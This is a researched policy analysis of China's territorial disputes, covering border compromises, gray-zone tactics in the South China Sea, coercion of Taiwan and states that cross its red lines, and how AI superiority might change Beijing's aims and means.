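The theory also has gaps. Fravel says it cannot account for the hilltop assaults on Vietnam in the 1980s, which were meant to keep pressure on Hanoi and resist Soviet influence, and that the evidence is too thin to tell whether it explains China's 1994 occupation of Mischief Reef in the Spratlys. He excludes the 1979 war because its aims were not mainly territorial. Korea is excluded for the same reason, so the theory does not cover the two wars that caused most of the deaths. Mao's real fears are harder to check than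 the timing of troop movements, and for China's motives Fravel relies heavily on Chinese memoirs and military histories, several of which call the battles "counterattacks in self-defence" in their titles.

### Borders settled by compromise

China has given up claims more often than it has fought for them. Fravel's earlier article, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), found that China had offered substantial compromises in 17 of the 23 disputes, and 15 of those ended in a settlement. China accepted 6 per cent of the land it disputed with Nepal, 18 per cent with Burma, 22 per cent with Kazakhstan and 29 per cent with Mongolia. It received 60 per cent of the land it disputed with Pakistan, but gave Pakistan some other land as part of the deal.

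China also broadly accepted the land borders left by the nineteenth-century treaties it calls unequal. Its neighbours had feared it would demand back the almost 2 million square kilometres it lost under those treaties.

These percentages depend on how much China first claimed, and a government that claims too much can look generous when it drops part of its claim. Even so, most of these neighbours were far weaker than China, and it could probably have held out for more.

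China's willingness to compromise depended on the kind of territory. It offered a compromise at least once in each of its 16 land frontier disputes, but in only one of its four disputes over offshore islands, and never over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao. The disputes over Hong Kong and Macao were settled when Britain and Portugal agreed to hand them over.

Fravel attributes the compromises to trouble at home. Tibetans, Uyghurs and other minorities live along much of China's land frontier, and the CCP's control there was weak in the PRC's early years. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, and again during separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s, Beijing offered neighbours land in return for closing their borders to rebels, denying them shelter and recognising Chinese rule. It also made concessions when famine or the Tiananmen protests of 1989 threatened the regime as a whole, because it needed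 trade and quiet borders.

This theory explains why China compromised in eight disputes in the 1990s even though it was quickly growing stronger. It also makes those concessions weaker evidence of a permanent lack of interest in land. China's borders with India and Bhutan are still unsettled. China reportedly once offered to accept 24 per cent of the land it disputes with Bhutan, but satellite images have since shown Chinese villages on land that Bhutan claims.

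### Less to fear, less reason to compromise

These two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a China with AI superiority. If China fights mainly when it fears its position is weakening, dominance should remove many of its reasons to fight. India could not threaten that position by building a few dozen mountain posts, and no new alliance would convince Beijing that it had to act soon rather than wait.

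But waiting would help China because the other side would have less and less hope of resisting. A neighbour might then hand over islands or a mountain pass without a fight, and this would count as peace in a study of armed clashes. Fewer wars would save lives, but other countries could still lose territory.

If AI surveillance let China watch its frontier closely, it would need less help from neighbours against separatists, so it would also have less reason to concede land in return. Existing border treaties might survive, since reopening them would make new enemies for fairly little territory. Countries that still have territorial disputes with China, such as India and Japan, would be more vulnerable.

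The period before anyone achieves dominance may be more dangerous than what follows. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a lasting lead in AI, they might expect China's position over Taiwan and everywhere else to get steadily worse. Fravel's reasoning suggests that this expectation would tempt a government to use force. He applies it to the balance in particular disputes rather than to the overall balance of power, so extending it to a lead in AI goes beyond his evidence. Still, the 12-to-24-month American lead that Anthropic recommends may carry this risk.

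### Did China stay close to home by choice?

China has mostly attacked countries on its borders, though South Vietnam had no land border with China when the two fought over the Paracels. People who doubt that China is aggressive often cite this pattern, but it proves little by itself, mainly because China could not have gone much further. For most of its history the PLA had few ships and aircraft that could carry an army overseas or supply it there. Many empires also grew by conquering one neighbour after another.

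The objection is strongest at sea, where China had claims it could not enforce. In 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen in the western Paracels and expelled them from several islands, and China lacked the navy to respond. By 1974 it had enough ships, and it took those islands. China could not have held reefs in the more distant Spratlys in the 1970s, but by 1988 it could, and it occupied six. Rivals' advances may have prompted both moves, as Fravel argues, but China made them only once its navy was able to.

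He also notes that China took a seventh reef, Mischief Reef, in 1994 but had not used force in the Spratlys since then, even though its navy had improved greatly. In 2008 he considered the dispute there "effectively neutralized". That now looks too optimistic given China's later island-building and coast guard pressure, although China has mostly pressed its claims without gunfire.

On land, limited reach explains much less of China's restraint. The PLA could easily have marched into several weak neighbours, but China settled for a minority of the territory it disputed with them. Some, such as Mongolia, a Soviet ally, had protection. But Burma had no great-power protector in 1960, and China still left it with most of the disputed land. So weakness delayed China in pursuing its claims, but there is little sign that weakness alone kept it from conquering land it did not claim.

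No episode since 1949 shows how China would behave if it could easily defeat distant countries. The closest precedent for using force beyond the territory it claims may be the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, a short attack to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia. If its military could reach further, China could do the same to much more distant states. But one case is weak evidence, especially since the attack did not make Vietnam leave Cambodia.

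## How has China pressed its claims in the South China Sea?

Since 1988 China has extended its control in the South China Sea almost entirely without gunfire. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam also claim parts of the sea, which has rich fisheries, some oil and gas, and busy shipping lanes. China holds all the Paracel Islands in the north-west. In the Spratlys, further south, several governments hold reefs and islets, often close to one another.

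Chinese maps show a line of dashes, usually called the nine-dash line, enclosing up to 90 per cent of the sea, according to Radio Free Asia's *Detailed US government study declares China’s maritime claims unlawful* (2022). China's Nationalist government published an early version in the late 1940s, and the PRC inherited it. Beijing has never explained exactly what the line means. It could be a claim to the islands inside it, to the fish and oil, or to the water as well.

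### What the law allows

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996, a country's rights over the sea depend on the land it owns. A rock that stays above water at high tide gives its owner a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). An island that can support a community or an economy of its own also gives its owner an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of 200 nautical miles, where the owner controls fishing and drilling. A reef that is under water at high tide gives neither, even if a country builds it up with sand.

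The Philippines took China to arbitration under the convention in 2013, and five arbitrators ruled unanimously in July 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) explains that they found no legal basis for Chinese historic rights to resources inside the line. Chinese crews had long fished there, but so had others, and China had never kept them out. The arbitrators also found that nothing in the Spratlys qualifies for an EEZ. Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal therefore lie in the Philippine zone, and China had broken the law by building on Mischief Reef. The arbitrators did not decide who owns any island or rock.

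China refused to take part and calls the award void. *China Stays Committed to Peace, Stability and Order* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the case was really about sovereignty, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had formally excluded from compulsory arbitration. It also complains that the United States has not ratified the convention yet claims a full EEZ around Johnston Atoll, which covers 0.18 square kilometres. That complaint is fair, but it does not weaken the Philippines' case. The argument against the tribunal's jurisdiction is also weak, because the convention lets a tribunal settle disputes over its own jurisdiction, and this one considered China's objections and rejected them.

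The arbitrators cannot enforce the award, as DW's *Court finds China in wrong in S. China Sea* (2016) pointed out. China nevertheless developed new legal arguments after its defeat, according to Pham's *Lawfare in the South China Sea*. It now puts more weight on four island groups, treating each as a single unit with its own waters, an approach the arbitrators had already rejected for the Spratlys. It also still asserts historic rights.

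### How gray-zone pressure works

Gray-zone action suits China here because the Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951. An armed attack on Philippine ships could bring in American forces, but blocking a fishing boat probably wouldn't.

Chinese fishing boats are often the first to arrive at a disputed reef. Many belong to a maritime militia, which includes professional crews and subsidised commercial fishermen with some militia training, according to The Maritime Executive's *China's Maritime Militia Was More Active Than Ever in 2025*. They gather in large numbers at reefs such as Whitsun, in the Spratlys. If a rival government ignores them, they stay, but if it sends its navy, it appears to be using warships against civilians.

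Coast guard ships then follow, crowd and block other vessels. BusinessWorld's *Philippines* (2026) reports that in January 2026, a Chinese warship and a coast guard ship came within 30 metres of a Filipino fishing boat near Scarborough Shoal with their sirens on, and the boat's captain turned away. Staying on course would have risked a collision with a much larger ship. When blocking fails, Chinese crews use water cannon, which can injure people and damage equipment, but if the other side responded with guns, it would be the first to open fire.

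China usually begins an occupation with small structures that few governments would fight over. By the time it has built a base, removing it would mean a war. Jay Tarriela, a Philippine Coast Guard spokesman quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), recalls that Beijing described its first structures on Mischief Reef in the 1990s as shelters for fishermen. The reef now has a runway, hangars, radar and missiles.

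China created about 3,500 acres (14 square kilometres) of land in the Spratlys between 2013 and 2017, and has since used the new ports to patrol continuously, according to CSIS's *The Ripple Effects of Vietnam’s Island-Building in the South China Sea*. During the arbitration, Beijing insisted that this construction was not military. The arbitrators accepted this, which is partly why they could rule on the construction, since the convention exempts disputes about military activities.

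Beijing also presses its claims by decree. It has set up a "city" called Sansha in the Paracels to administer the whole sea, and it draws official boundaries around reefs. It can then describe its patrols as ordinary policing. Foreign captains must either obey Chinese orders, which helps to confirm Chinese jurisdiction, or refuse and give the coast guard a pretext to act.

The Philippines has used a similar method at Second Thomas Shoal. In 1999 it deliberately grounded an old warship there, the Sierra Madre, and has kept a garrison on board ever since. China cannot remove the ship without attacking soldiers, so it has harassed the boats that serve the ship. In 2024 a Chinese boat rammed a Philippine one and a soldier lost his thumb, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guardsman Hits Philippine Sailor in the Head in Latest Clash* (2026). The two governments agreed to reduce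 tensions that July, but in July 2026 their crews fought with poles and batons beside the ship. Anadolu's *China rejects Philippine assault allegations* (2026) reports that each side accuses the other of starting the fight.

In October 2026 the Philippine defence secretary said that towing the Sierra Madre away would be an act of war, according to UA.News' *China holds drone drills near disputed shoals*. Chinese coast guard crews have trained nearby with drones and water cannon, but the ship is still there after 27 years. In this case China is the one that must either accept the ship's presence or start a fight.

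### Scarborough Shoal, 2012 to 2026

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef and rocks around a lagoon, about 124 nautical miles from the main Philippine island of Luzon. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese patrol ships intervened. The Philippine ships eventually withdrew to end the standoff, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. This resembles the pattern Fravel found in earlier disputes, in which China reacts to a rival's move, but the reaction left China holding a shoal it had not held before.

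For years China kept little at Scarborough Shoal apart from ships and an occasional floating barrier. It sometimes let Filipinos fish around the shoal and sometimes kept them away. China has pressed its claim much harder since 2024. In November of that year it published baselines for the shoal, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel. Beijing announced that it had driven the Philippine ships away and did not mention the collision.

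In September 2025 China declared part of Scarborough Shoal a nature reserve. Bao (2026), in *The Rationality of China's Coast Guard Operations in the South China Sea*, treats the reserve as ordinary administration of Chinese territory. Philippine officials called it a pretext for occupation, according to UA.News' *China conducts combat-readiness patrols near Scarborough Shoal*. The reserve looks odd given China's environmental record in these waters. The arbitrators had found that China's island-building severely damaged coral reefs and that Chinese officials knew Chinese crews were harvesting endangered turtles and giant clams.

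Philippine patrols counted eight new buoys, antennas and other objects at the shoal between October 2025 and June 2026. The largest, a floating platform six metres square, appeared in the lagoon in May. Manila protested, and Beijing called the platform a temporary research facility. It was gone by 17 June (Sato, *Occupational Risk?*, 2026). By then, several Chinese coast guard ships were patrolling a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia boats inside it.

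On 23 and 24 July, Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine government vessels bringing fuel to fishermen. In October, Chinese ships watched a similar delivery at Scarborough Shoal without interfering, while 40 to 50 Filipino boats fished nearby, according to *Chinese ships seen near PH fuel distribution to fishermen at Scarborough Shoal* (2026). China's military announced combat-readiness patrols at the shoal soon afterwards, and again on 29 November. The Philippine military denied that the November patrol took place and accused Beijing of trying to create an illusion of control, according to Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026).

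China still does not fully control the shoal and has built nothing permanent on it. Sato notes that building a permanent structure or reclaiming land there would cross a traditional limit that Beijing has so far respected.

### The record in numbers

The best public figures come from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS. It counts "ship-days", so three ships on patrol for one day count as three ship-days. Its figures are minimums, because crews sometimes switch off the transmitters it tracks. The totals in the table cover six areas of the sea.

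| Year | Coast guard ship-days, six areas | At Scarborough | New Chinese land | Notable incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,652 | — | None significant | Collisions during a supply run to Second Thomas |
| 2024 | 1,939 | 516 | None significant | Soldier loses thumb at Second Thomas |
| 2025 | 2,183 | 1,099 | Dredging starts at Antelope Reef in October | Chinese ships collide near Scarborough; water cannon injures Filipinos there |
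| 2026 | — | 933 (January to June) | About 1,490 acres at Antelope Reef since dredging began | Sailor hit on the head at Second Thomas |

China moved many of its ships to Scarborough Shoal from elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2025, Chinese ship-days fell from 281 to 51 around Philippine-held Thitu Island and from 364 to 257 at the Luconia Shoals off Malaysia, according to AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize*. Chinese ships patrolled at Vanguard Bank, where Vietnam drills for oil and gas, on 310 days in 2022, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In 2025 they visited the bank itself on only 42 days.

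Bao objects that ship-days don't measure intent and can change with the weather or the rotation of vessels. He is right about intent, but weather is unlikely to double a total and then almost double the rate again. Official Philippine figures are less dramatic. The navy counted 41 Chinese vessels at four disputed features in the first week of 2026, which its spokesman described as within the normal range. Even so, Sato found encounters between Chinese and Philippine government ships near Scarborough on 112 days in the first half of 2026.

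### Beijing's defence

China has long answered criticism of its artificial islands by pointing out that others build them too. This reply was weak a decade ago, when Vietnam had created about 120 acres in the Spratlys and China almost 3,000, according to AMTI's *Vietnam's Island Building*. It is much stronger now that Vietnam has about 2,771 acres of artificial land, as AMTI's *Keeping Score* reports. *Could Vietnam's new South China Sea bases open a 'Pandora's box'* (Pollock and Symon, 2026) describes work on all 21 features that Vietnam holds.

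China has about 5,460 acres across the whole sea. Much of the recent increase is at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, China's first major island-building since 2017. AMTI's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef?* describes what looks like groundwork for a runway there. A bigger difference between China and Vietnam is how they use their islands. China uses its bases to sustain patrols that stop Filipinos from fishing in waters where the arbitrators upheld their rights. Vietnam has not finished its bases, so it is too early to know how it will use them.

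Beijing also says that shipping can move freely through the South China Sea, and merchant ships do cross it without trouble. China depends on that traffic as much as anyone. But it maintains that a coastal state may require foreign warships to give notice or get permission before entering its territorial sea. Free passage for cargo also does not help fishermen who cannot reach their fishing grounds.

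Few people have died in these confrontations since the naval clash of 1988. Bao argues that China shows restraint by relying on its coast guard when it could have sent its navy. This is partly right, although warships now appear regularly at Scarborough and one was involved in the 2025 collision. The low death toll matters to the people who live and work in the area, but it is less useful as evidence that China's aims are modest, because gray-zone pressure is meant to win control without killing anyone.

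### Did China's aims grow, or only its means?

China's claim is older than the People's Republic and has not obviously expanded. Chinese coast guard ships sometimes cross the dashed line that marks the claim to intercept Philippine vessels, but Beijing has not redrawn the line to take in more sea. China now has more ships and closer ports, and it tries to control more of what happens inside the line. This suggests that its capabilities have grown more than its goals.

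Scarborough Shoal complicates that answer, because Chinese and Filipino crews had both fished there for generations, and owning the rocks would not oblige China to keep Filipinos away. Beijing may always have wanted exclusive control but lacked the ships to enforce it, or it may have started to want it once it was possible. These explanations are very hard to tell apart from outside, because China's claim was vague enough to fit either. In both cases, China used its new strength to control more of what it already claimed.

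China has not used that strength everywhere it could. Vietnam has been enlarging its outposts inside the dashed line for five years, and China has not stopped it. China's navy could probably overrun most of the small garrisons in the Spratlys, but that would risk war with Vietnam, or with the Philippines and its ally, the United States.

AI superiority could remove much of that risk. Manila's warning about the Sierra Madre would deter China less if the United States could no longer credibly threaten to intervene. China would also have less need to ration its patrols. In 2025 it cut patrols at several reefs while building up its presence at Scarborough. With enough cheap drones and automated tracking, it could keep a similar perimeter around many reefs at once.

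## What does pressure on Taiwan show about the limits of China's territorial aims?

Taiwan has about 23 million people, far more than any other place that China claims but does not control. The PRC has never governed it. China's last imperial dynasty, the Qing, ceded the island to Japan in 1895 after losing a war, and China's Nationalist government took it over when Japan surrendered in 1945. Since the Nationalists retreated there in 1949, Taiwan has had its own government, army and currency. Its people have elected their president directly since 1996.

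Beijing set out its claim to Taiwan in *The Taiwan Question and “Reunification” of China*, a white paper published in August 1993 by the Taiwan Affairs Office and the State Council Information Office. The paper bases the claim on centuries of Chinese settlement and on the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies said that Japan must return the island. Taiwan's government answers that only the island's people can decide its future. Foreign governments are less united than Beijing suggests. According to the white paper, all 157 countries that then had diplomatic relations with the PRC recognised Taiwan as part of China. But it also quotes the American position, which only "acknowledges" that China holds this view.

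China wrote its conditions for using force into law in March 2005. JURIST's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) reproduces the text, under which the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would lead to it, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". Beijing alone decides whether the last condition has been met, so it could use force even if Taiwan did nothing new. But the law sets no deadline, so Beijing can also postpone a war indefinitely without appearing to give up.

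### Pressure short of war

Chinese military aircraft regularly enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area extending well beyond Taiwan's airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. Taiwan may intercept the Chinese aircraft only if they enter its airspace, according to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* The flights test Taiwan's responses and wear out its pilots and aircraft. Their number rose from 380 in 2020 to 960 in 2021, according to figures from Taiwan's ruling party in the Taipei Times. The party's later figures appear to include all Chinese aircraft detected near Taiwan, so the table lists the two counts separately.

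| Year | Flights into the zone | All aircraft detected | Major exercises around Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,740 | — | August, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei |
| 2023 | About 1,700 | 4,734 | Joint Sword (April) |
| 2024 | About 3,070 | 5,107 | Joint Sword-2024A (May) and 2024B (October) |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 5,709 | Strait Thunder-2025A (April); Justice Mission-2025 (December) |
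| 2026, to 29 November | — | About 2,580 | None named |

For 2024, ASPI's *China's military coercion of Taiwan* gives 3,615 flights into the zone, well above the figure in the table, which matches Jamestown's.

China's exercises around Taiwan have become more like preparations for a blockade. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, report that during the Justice Mission-2025 exercise China placed drill zones around Taiwan's main ports and disrupted 857 international flights. Chinese forces fired 27 rockets into waters north of the port of Keelung, and some drill zones reached inside Taiwan's territorial sea. The exercise came after the United States approved a record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan. Unlike in 2022, however, China did not fire ballistic missiles over the island.

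Flights then fell, and by early November 2026 China had sent 49 per cent fewer aircraft than in the same period of 2025 (ABC Color, *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas*, 2026). Experts suggest better relations with Washington as one reason (Zhang, *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Lin and her colleagues had already suggested that purges of senior officers might have caused a smaller dip in late 2025 by limiting what the PLA could do.

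Meanwhile, China increased its coast guard activity. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 66 incursions by Chinese government vessels in the first ten months of the year. On 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections, its military detected no Chinese aircraft but still saw nine warships and four government ships (黃, 2026, *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機*). China had flown a 30-aircraft patrol the day before.

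People disagree about how to interpret a large Chinese deployment that autumn. A Taiwanese security official described an unannounced exercise with more than 100 vessels, bigger than Justice Mission-2025, according to UA.News' *Taiwan says China held drills with more than 100 vessels*. Two American research institutes thought China might be practising how to isolate Taiwan, according to UA.News' *Analysts suggest China may be practicing Taiwan isolation*. But *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the deployment was probably several overlapping operations. Even if it was, the ships gained practice in waters they would need to control during a blockade.

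Beijing also works to isolate Taiwan diplomatically. Ten governments switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing between 2016 and January 2024, leaving 12 that recognized Taipei. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer for eight years, when its government was friendlier to Beijing, but China has kept it out since 2017.

Sabotage is harder to prove. In February 2023 two Chinese vessels cut both undersea cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the mainland, and about 14,000 residents had poor internet for weeks. Taiwan did not establish that this was deliberate, and ships around the world often damage cables by accident. In 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a freighter for intentionally cutting a cable, but it did not find that Beijing had ordered him to. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported an average of 2.6 million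 Chinese cyberattacks a day on critical infrastructure in 2025, a total that probably includes many trivial attempts.

China's trade measures against Taiwan have mostly hit products it can easily do without. It banned Taiwanese pineapples in 2021 and many other foods in 2022. In 2024 it ended tariff cuts on 146 products, mainly chemicals, textiles and machinery, but it kept buying the computer chips its factories need.

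Together these measures suggest that China wants to control Taiwan, would prefer to gain control without a war, and adjusts its pressure in response to events. In October 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, gave a speech without his usual statement that Taiwan and China are "not subordinate to each other", and China did not hold the large exercise that many people had expected. Neither that restraint nor the fall in flights shows that China is losing interest in Taiwan.

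### What Taiwan would be allowed to keep

Beijing's terms for Taiwan have become harsher as China has grown stronger. In its 1993 white paper, Beijing offered to let Taiwan keep its own army, courts and legislature and run its own political and financial affairs. It also promised not to send troops or officials to the island. It repeated that promise in its 2000 white paper, *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue*, and said any subject was open to negotiation if Taiwan accepted that there was only one China. In the same document, it added an early version of its threat to use force if Taiwan indefinitely refused to negotiate.

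In August 2022, days after Pelosi's visit, Beijing published *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022). It dropped the earlier promise not to send troops or officials to Taiwan, according to Inquirer News' *China withdraws promise not to send troops to Taiwan after unification*. It also dropped the offer to discuss anything and the assurance that Taiwan could keep its army. China still offered "a high degree of autonomy", but only "provided that" China's sovereignty, security and development interests were guaranteed, according to the People's Daily's *China issues white paper on Taiwan question, envisioning new SAR after reunification* (2022). Beijing would presumably judge whether they were. In the same summary, the people who would be "masters of the region" are those who support reunification, which leaves out most people in Taiwan today.

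Other things had changed besides China's strength. Taiwanese voters had rejected Beijing's offer for decades, and Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong had made a similar promise of autonomy hard to believe. Beijing may have concluded that generous terms no longer gained it anything. Still, it made its best offer when it had little chance of conquering the island, and withdrew part of that offer when conquest had become a more realistic threat. If that pattern continued, a China with AI superiority might claim no more territory than it does now but offer much less to the people living there.

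### Which claims have grown?

| Claim | Who controls it | Has the claim changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan's government | Same territory, harsher terms since 2022 |
| Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands | Japan | Unchanged since China announced it in 1971 |
| Indian border | India holds most of the eastern area, China most of the western one | Similar territory, but less willingness to concede the east |
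| Bhutan | Mostly Bhutan; China occupies some areas | Grew in 2020 |
| South China Sea | Several governments | Shrank in the 1950s; China now enforces it over a wider area |

The Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, in the East China Sea, are uninhabited and cover about 7 square kilometres. Beijing publicly claimed them only after a UN-backed survey suggested there might be oil nearby, although it argues that they had always belonged to Taiwan. Lin and colleagues found Chinese government ships near the islands on 357 days in 2025, slightly more than in 2023. But the ships' entries into the territorial sea fell from 129 in 2023 to 89 in 2025.

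In 1960 Zhou Enlai suggested that China could accept Indian control of the eastern part of their disputed border if India accepted Chinese control of Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west that China uses to link Xinjiang and Tibet. Since the mid-1980s Beijing has demanded concessions in the east as well. It calls the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh "South Tibet" and has published several lists of Chinese names for places there.

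Bhutan is a clearer case of expansion. In 2020 China objected to international funding for the Sakteng wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan, saying the area was disputed. Bhutan replied that China had not raised the dispute in any of their 24 rounds of border talks since 1984. The sanctuary covers roughly 740 square kilometres, a small area for China but quite a large one for Bhutan.

At sea, China removed two dashes from its map in the early 1950s that had marked its claim in the gulf it shares with Vietnam. Later maps add a dash east of Taiwan, which follows from the existing claim to the island but has grown in practical importance. Chinese coast guard ships have patrolled east of Taiwan since June 2026, in waters Beijing describes as under its jurisdiction, according to CNA's *China launches coast guard patrol east of Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's coast guard links the patrols to an announcement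 by Japan and the Philippines that they would negotiate their sea boundary, according to Khaleej Times' *Taiwan says China using militia boats to expand 'battlefield preparation'* (2026). The claim to Taiwan is therefore already bringing China into new disputes with its neighbours.

Some Chinese territorial claims have lapsed. The PRC does not claim Mongolia, which the Qing ruled, and it settled its dispute with Tajikistan for about 4 per cent of the disputed land, although Tajikistan was very poor and had recently been through a civil war. China's official 2023 map showed as Chinese the whole of an island it had agreed to share with Russia, but both governments said afterwards that their border was settled.

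Japan worries most about Okinawa. It was the centre of the Ryukyu Kingdom, which paid tribute to China's emperors until Japan annexed it in the 1870s. About 1.4 million people live in the prefecture, which also hosts most of the American forces in Japan. Mao's government supported Okinawa's return from American to Japanese rule. But in 2013 two scholars wrote in the People's Daily, the CCP's main newspaper, that its status was unresolved. Chinese state media published many similar arguments in late 2025, when Beijing was punishing Japan over remarks about Taiwan. The Chinese government has not claimed Okinawa. The commentary seems designed mainly to embarrass Japan, but it keeps in circulation an argument that a future government could use.

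The CCP adopted its claim to Taiwan only during the Second World War. In 1936 Mao had told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the party would support Taiwan's struggle for independence from Japan, much as it would support Korea's. The PRC has made no new claim to a large foreign population since it was founded, but the early reversal shows that historical arguments don't permanently settle which territories China claims.

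### Would the Philippines or Vietnam be next?

Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, thinks China would not stop at Taiwan. In his book *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), he argues that Beijing wants to dominate Asia and that its best strategy is to defeat the countries resisting it one at a time. He considers Taiwan the natural first target because it is close, China already claims it, and its loss would make other countries doubt American protection. The Philippines or Vietnam could then follow. Each victory would leave the remaining countries with fewer allies and more reason to submit.

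The 2025 study *What Does China Want?* takes the opposite view, that China's territorial aims are limited and have changed little. The record of China's claims mostly supports this. Beijing has never claimed Luzon or Hanoi, and since 1949 it has added only small areas to its claims. In early 2025 some Chinese social media users said Palawan, a large Philippine island, should belong to China, but Beijing did not endorse the idea.

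Colby's theory is compatible with this because it does not depend on territorial claims. He expects China to seek control over its neighbours' foreign policies, which it could achieve without annexing anything. If China defeated the Philippines, forced it to expel American forces and then withdrew, he would be largely right even though China had gained no territory.

A war over Taiwan would also make the evidence confusing. American forces have access to bases in northern Luzon, and China might attack them to keep the United States out of the war, even if its list of territorial claims were closed. China's conduct after winning would be more informative. If it cut back its landing forces, reopened the bases to ordinary use and negotiated over the remaining reefs, Colby would look wrong. New claims to inhabited Philippine or Vietnamese land would support him, as would a demand that either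 country seek Beijing's approval for its alliances.

Some of this evidence could appear before a war. China would need tankers, supply ships and distant bases to control the Philippines, but could invade Taiwan without most of them. These forces are weak evidence by themselves, since China also needs them to protect trade and to keep American ships away from Taiwan. Official demands would be better evidence. If Beijing asked Manila only to stay out of a war over Taiwan, that would fit limited aims. But if it demanded that Manila end its alliance with the United States, even after Taiwan had fallen, that would be hard to explain without something like Colby's theory.

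### What AI superiority would change

An invasion would be extremely difficult today. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Chinese troopships would have to cross it under attack from missiles, mines and drones. In 2023 CSIS published a war game that simulated an invasion 24 times. Taiwan survived in most runs, with American and usually Japanese help, although every side lost many ships and aircraft. The PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether it is ready for one and how its opponents could exploit its weaknesses.

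AI superiority could let China cross the Taiwan Strait with far fewer losses. Better surveillance could find the mobile launchers that Taiwan hides among hills and cities, and unmanned boats could clear mines without risking crews. Cyberattacks could cut Taiwanese commanders off from their units. Even with a large lead in software, China would still need enough ships, suitable weather and a place to land. A decisive advantage might remove the need to invade, if China could disable Taiwan's defences and threaten further harm.

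AI would help China blockade Taiwan sooner than it would help China invade. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. China already practises parts of a blockade. The drones and tracking that could seal off reefs in the South China Sea could also help it turn back Taiwan's supply ships for months. Today a blockade would threaten the supply of advanced chips, most of which Taiwan makes. If China no longer depended on Taiwan's chip factories, it would have less reason to protect them.

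Taiwan might lose outside help first. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and its presidents have usually avoided saying whether they would fight for the island. That uncertainty would probably still deter China if it led in AI by a year or two. If China had a decisive advantage, an American promise to intervene would be worth little, and Taiwan's leaders would know this when Beijing presented its terms.

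The Philippine and Vietnamese governments would know it too. They might give up their outposts in the Spratlys, and the Philippines might ask American forces to leave, before China made any threat. Colby's prediction could then come true without a second war, even if Chinese leaders had wanted only Taiwan at first.

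## How does China punish states that cross its red lines?

Companies may lose business in China when their government angers Beijing, though most such governments are in no danger of attack. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a writer China had imprisoned for calling for democracy. Norway's government does not choose the winner, but Beijing cut off political contact with it, and Chinese ports put Norwegian salmon through slow and unusually strict health checks. Relations recovered only in December 2016, when Norway declared that it attached great importance to China's core interests and would not support actions that undermined them.

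### Bans that Beijing denies

Chinese officials rarely call these measures sanctions. *Just Do It*, a study of 31 episodes between 1990 and 2023, found that China carried out 27 without acknowledging them. The other four were open threats to punish American companies for selling weapons to Taiwan, and China did not carry them out.

Chinese officials usually give a technical reason for the punishment. When the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan Buddhist leader, visited Mongolia in 2002, China closed its border with the country for two days, citing "technical issues". It blamed pests when it blocked Philippine bananas during the two countries' 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal. After President Nicolas Sarkozy of France met the Dalai Lama in December 2008, China put off buying Airbus aircraft from France, citing the "economic environment", but bought more of them from Germany.

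Beijing can also keep its tourists at home. South Korea lost about half its Chinese visitors in 2017, after it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar Beijing feared could reach deep into China. Chinese inspectors shut most of the South Korean company Lotte's supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Lotte had given up a golf course for the missile site, but many victims have no connection with the dispute. The American think tank CNAS (2018) found that Beijing generally picks groups with enough political influence to push for a change of policy, whether or not they had any part in the original one.

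In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open a de facto embassy in Vilnius. Lithuania sold too little to China for an import ban to hurt it much, so China asked multinational companies to cut ties with Lithuania, which threatened the Lithuanian factories that supplied them.

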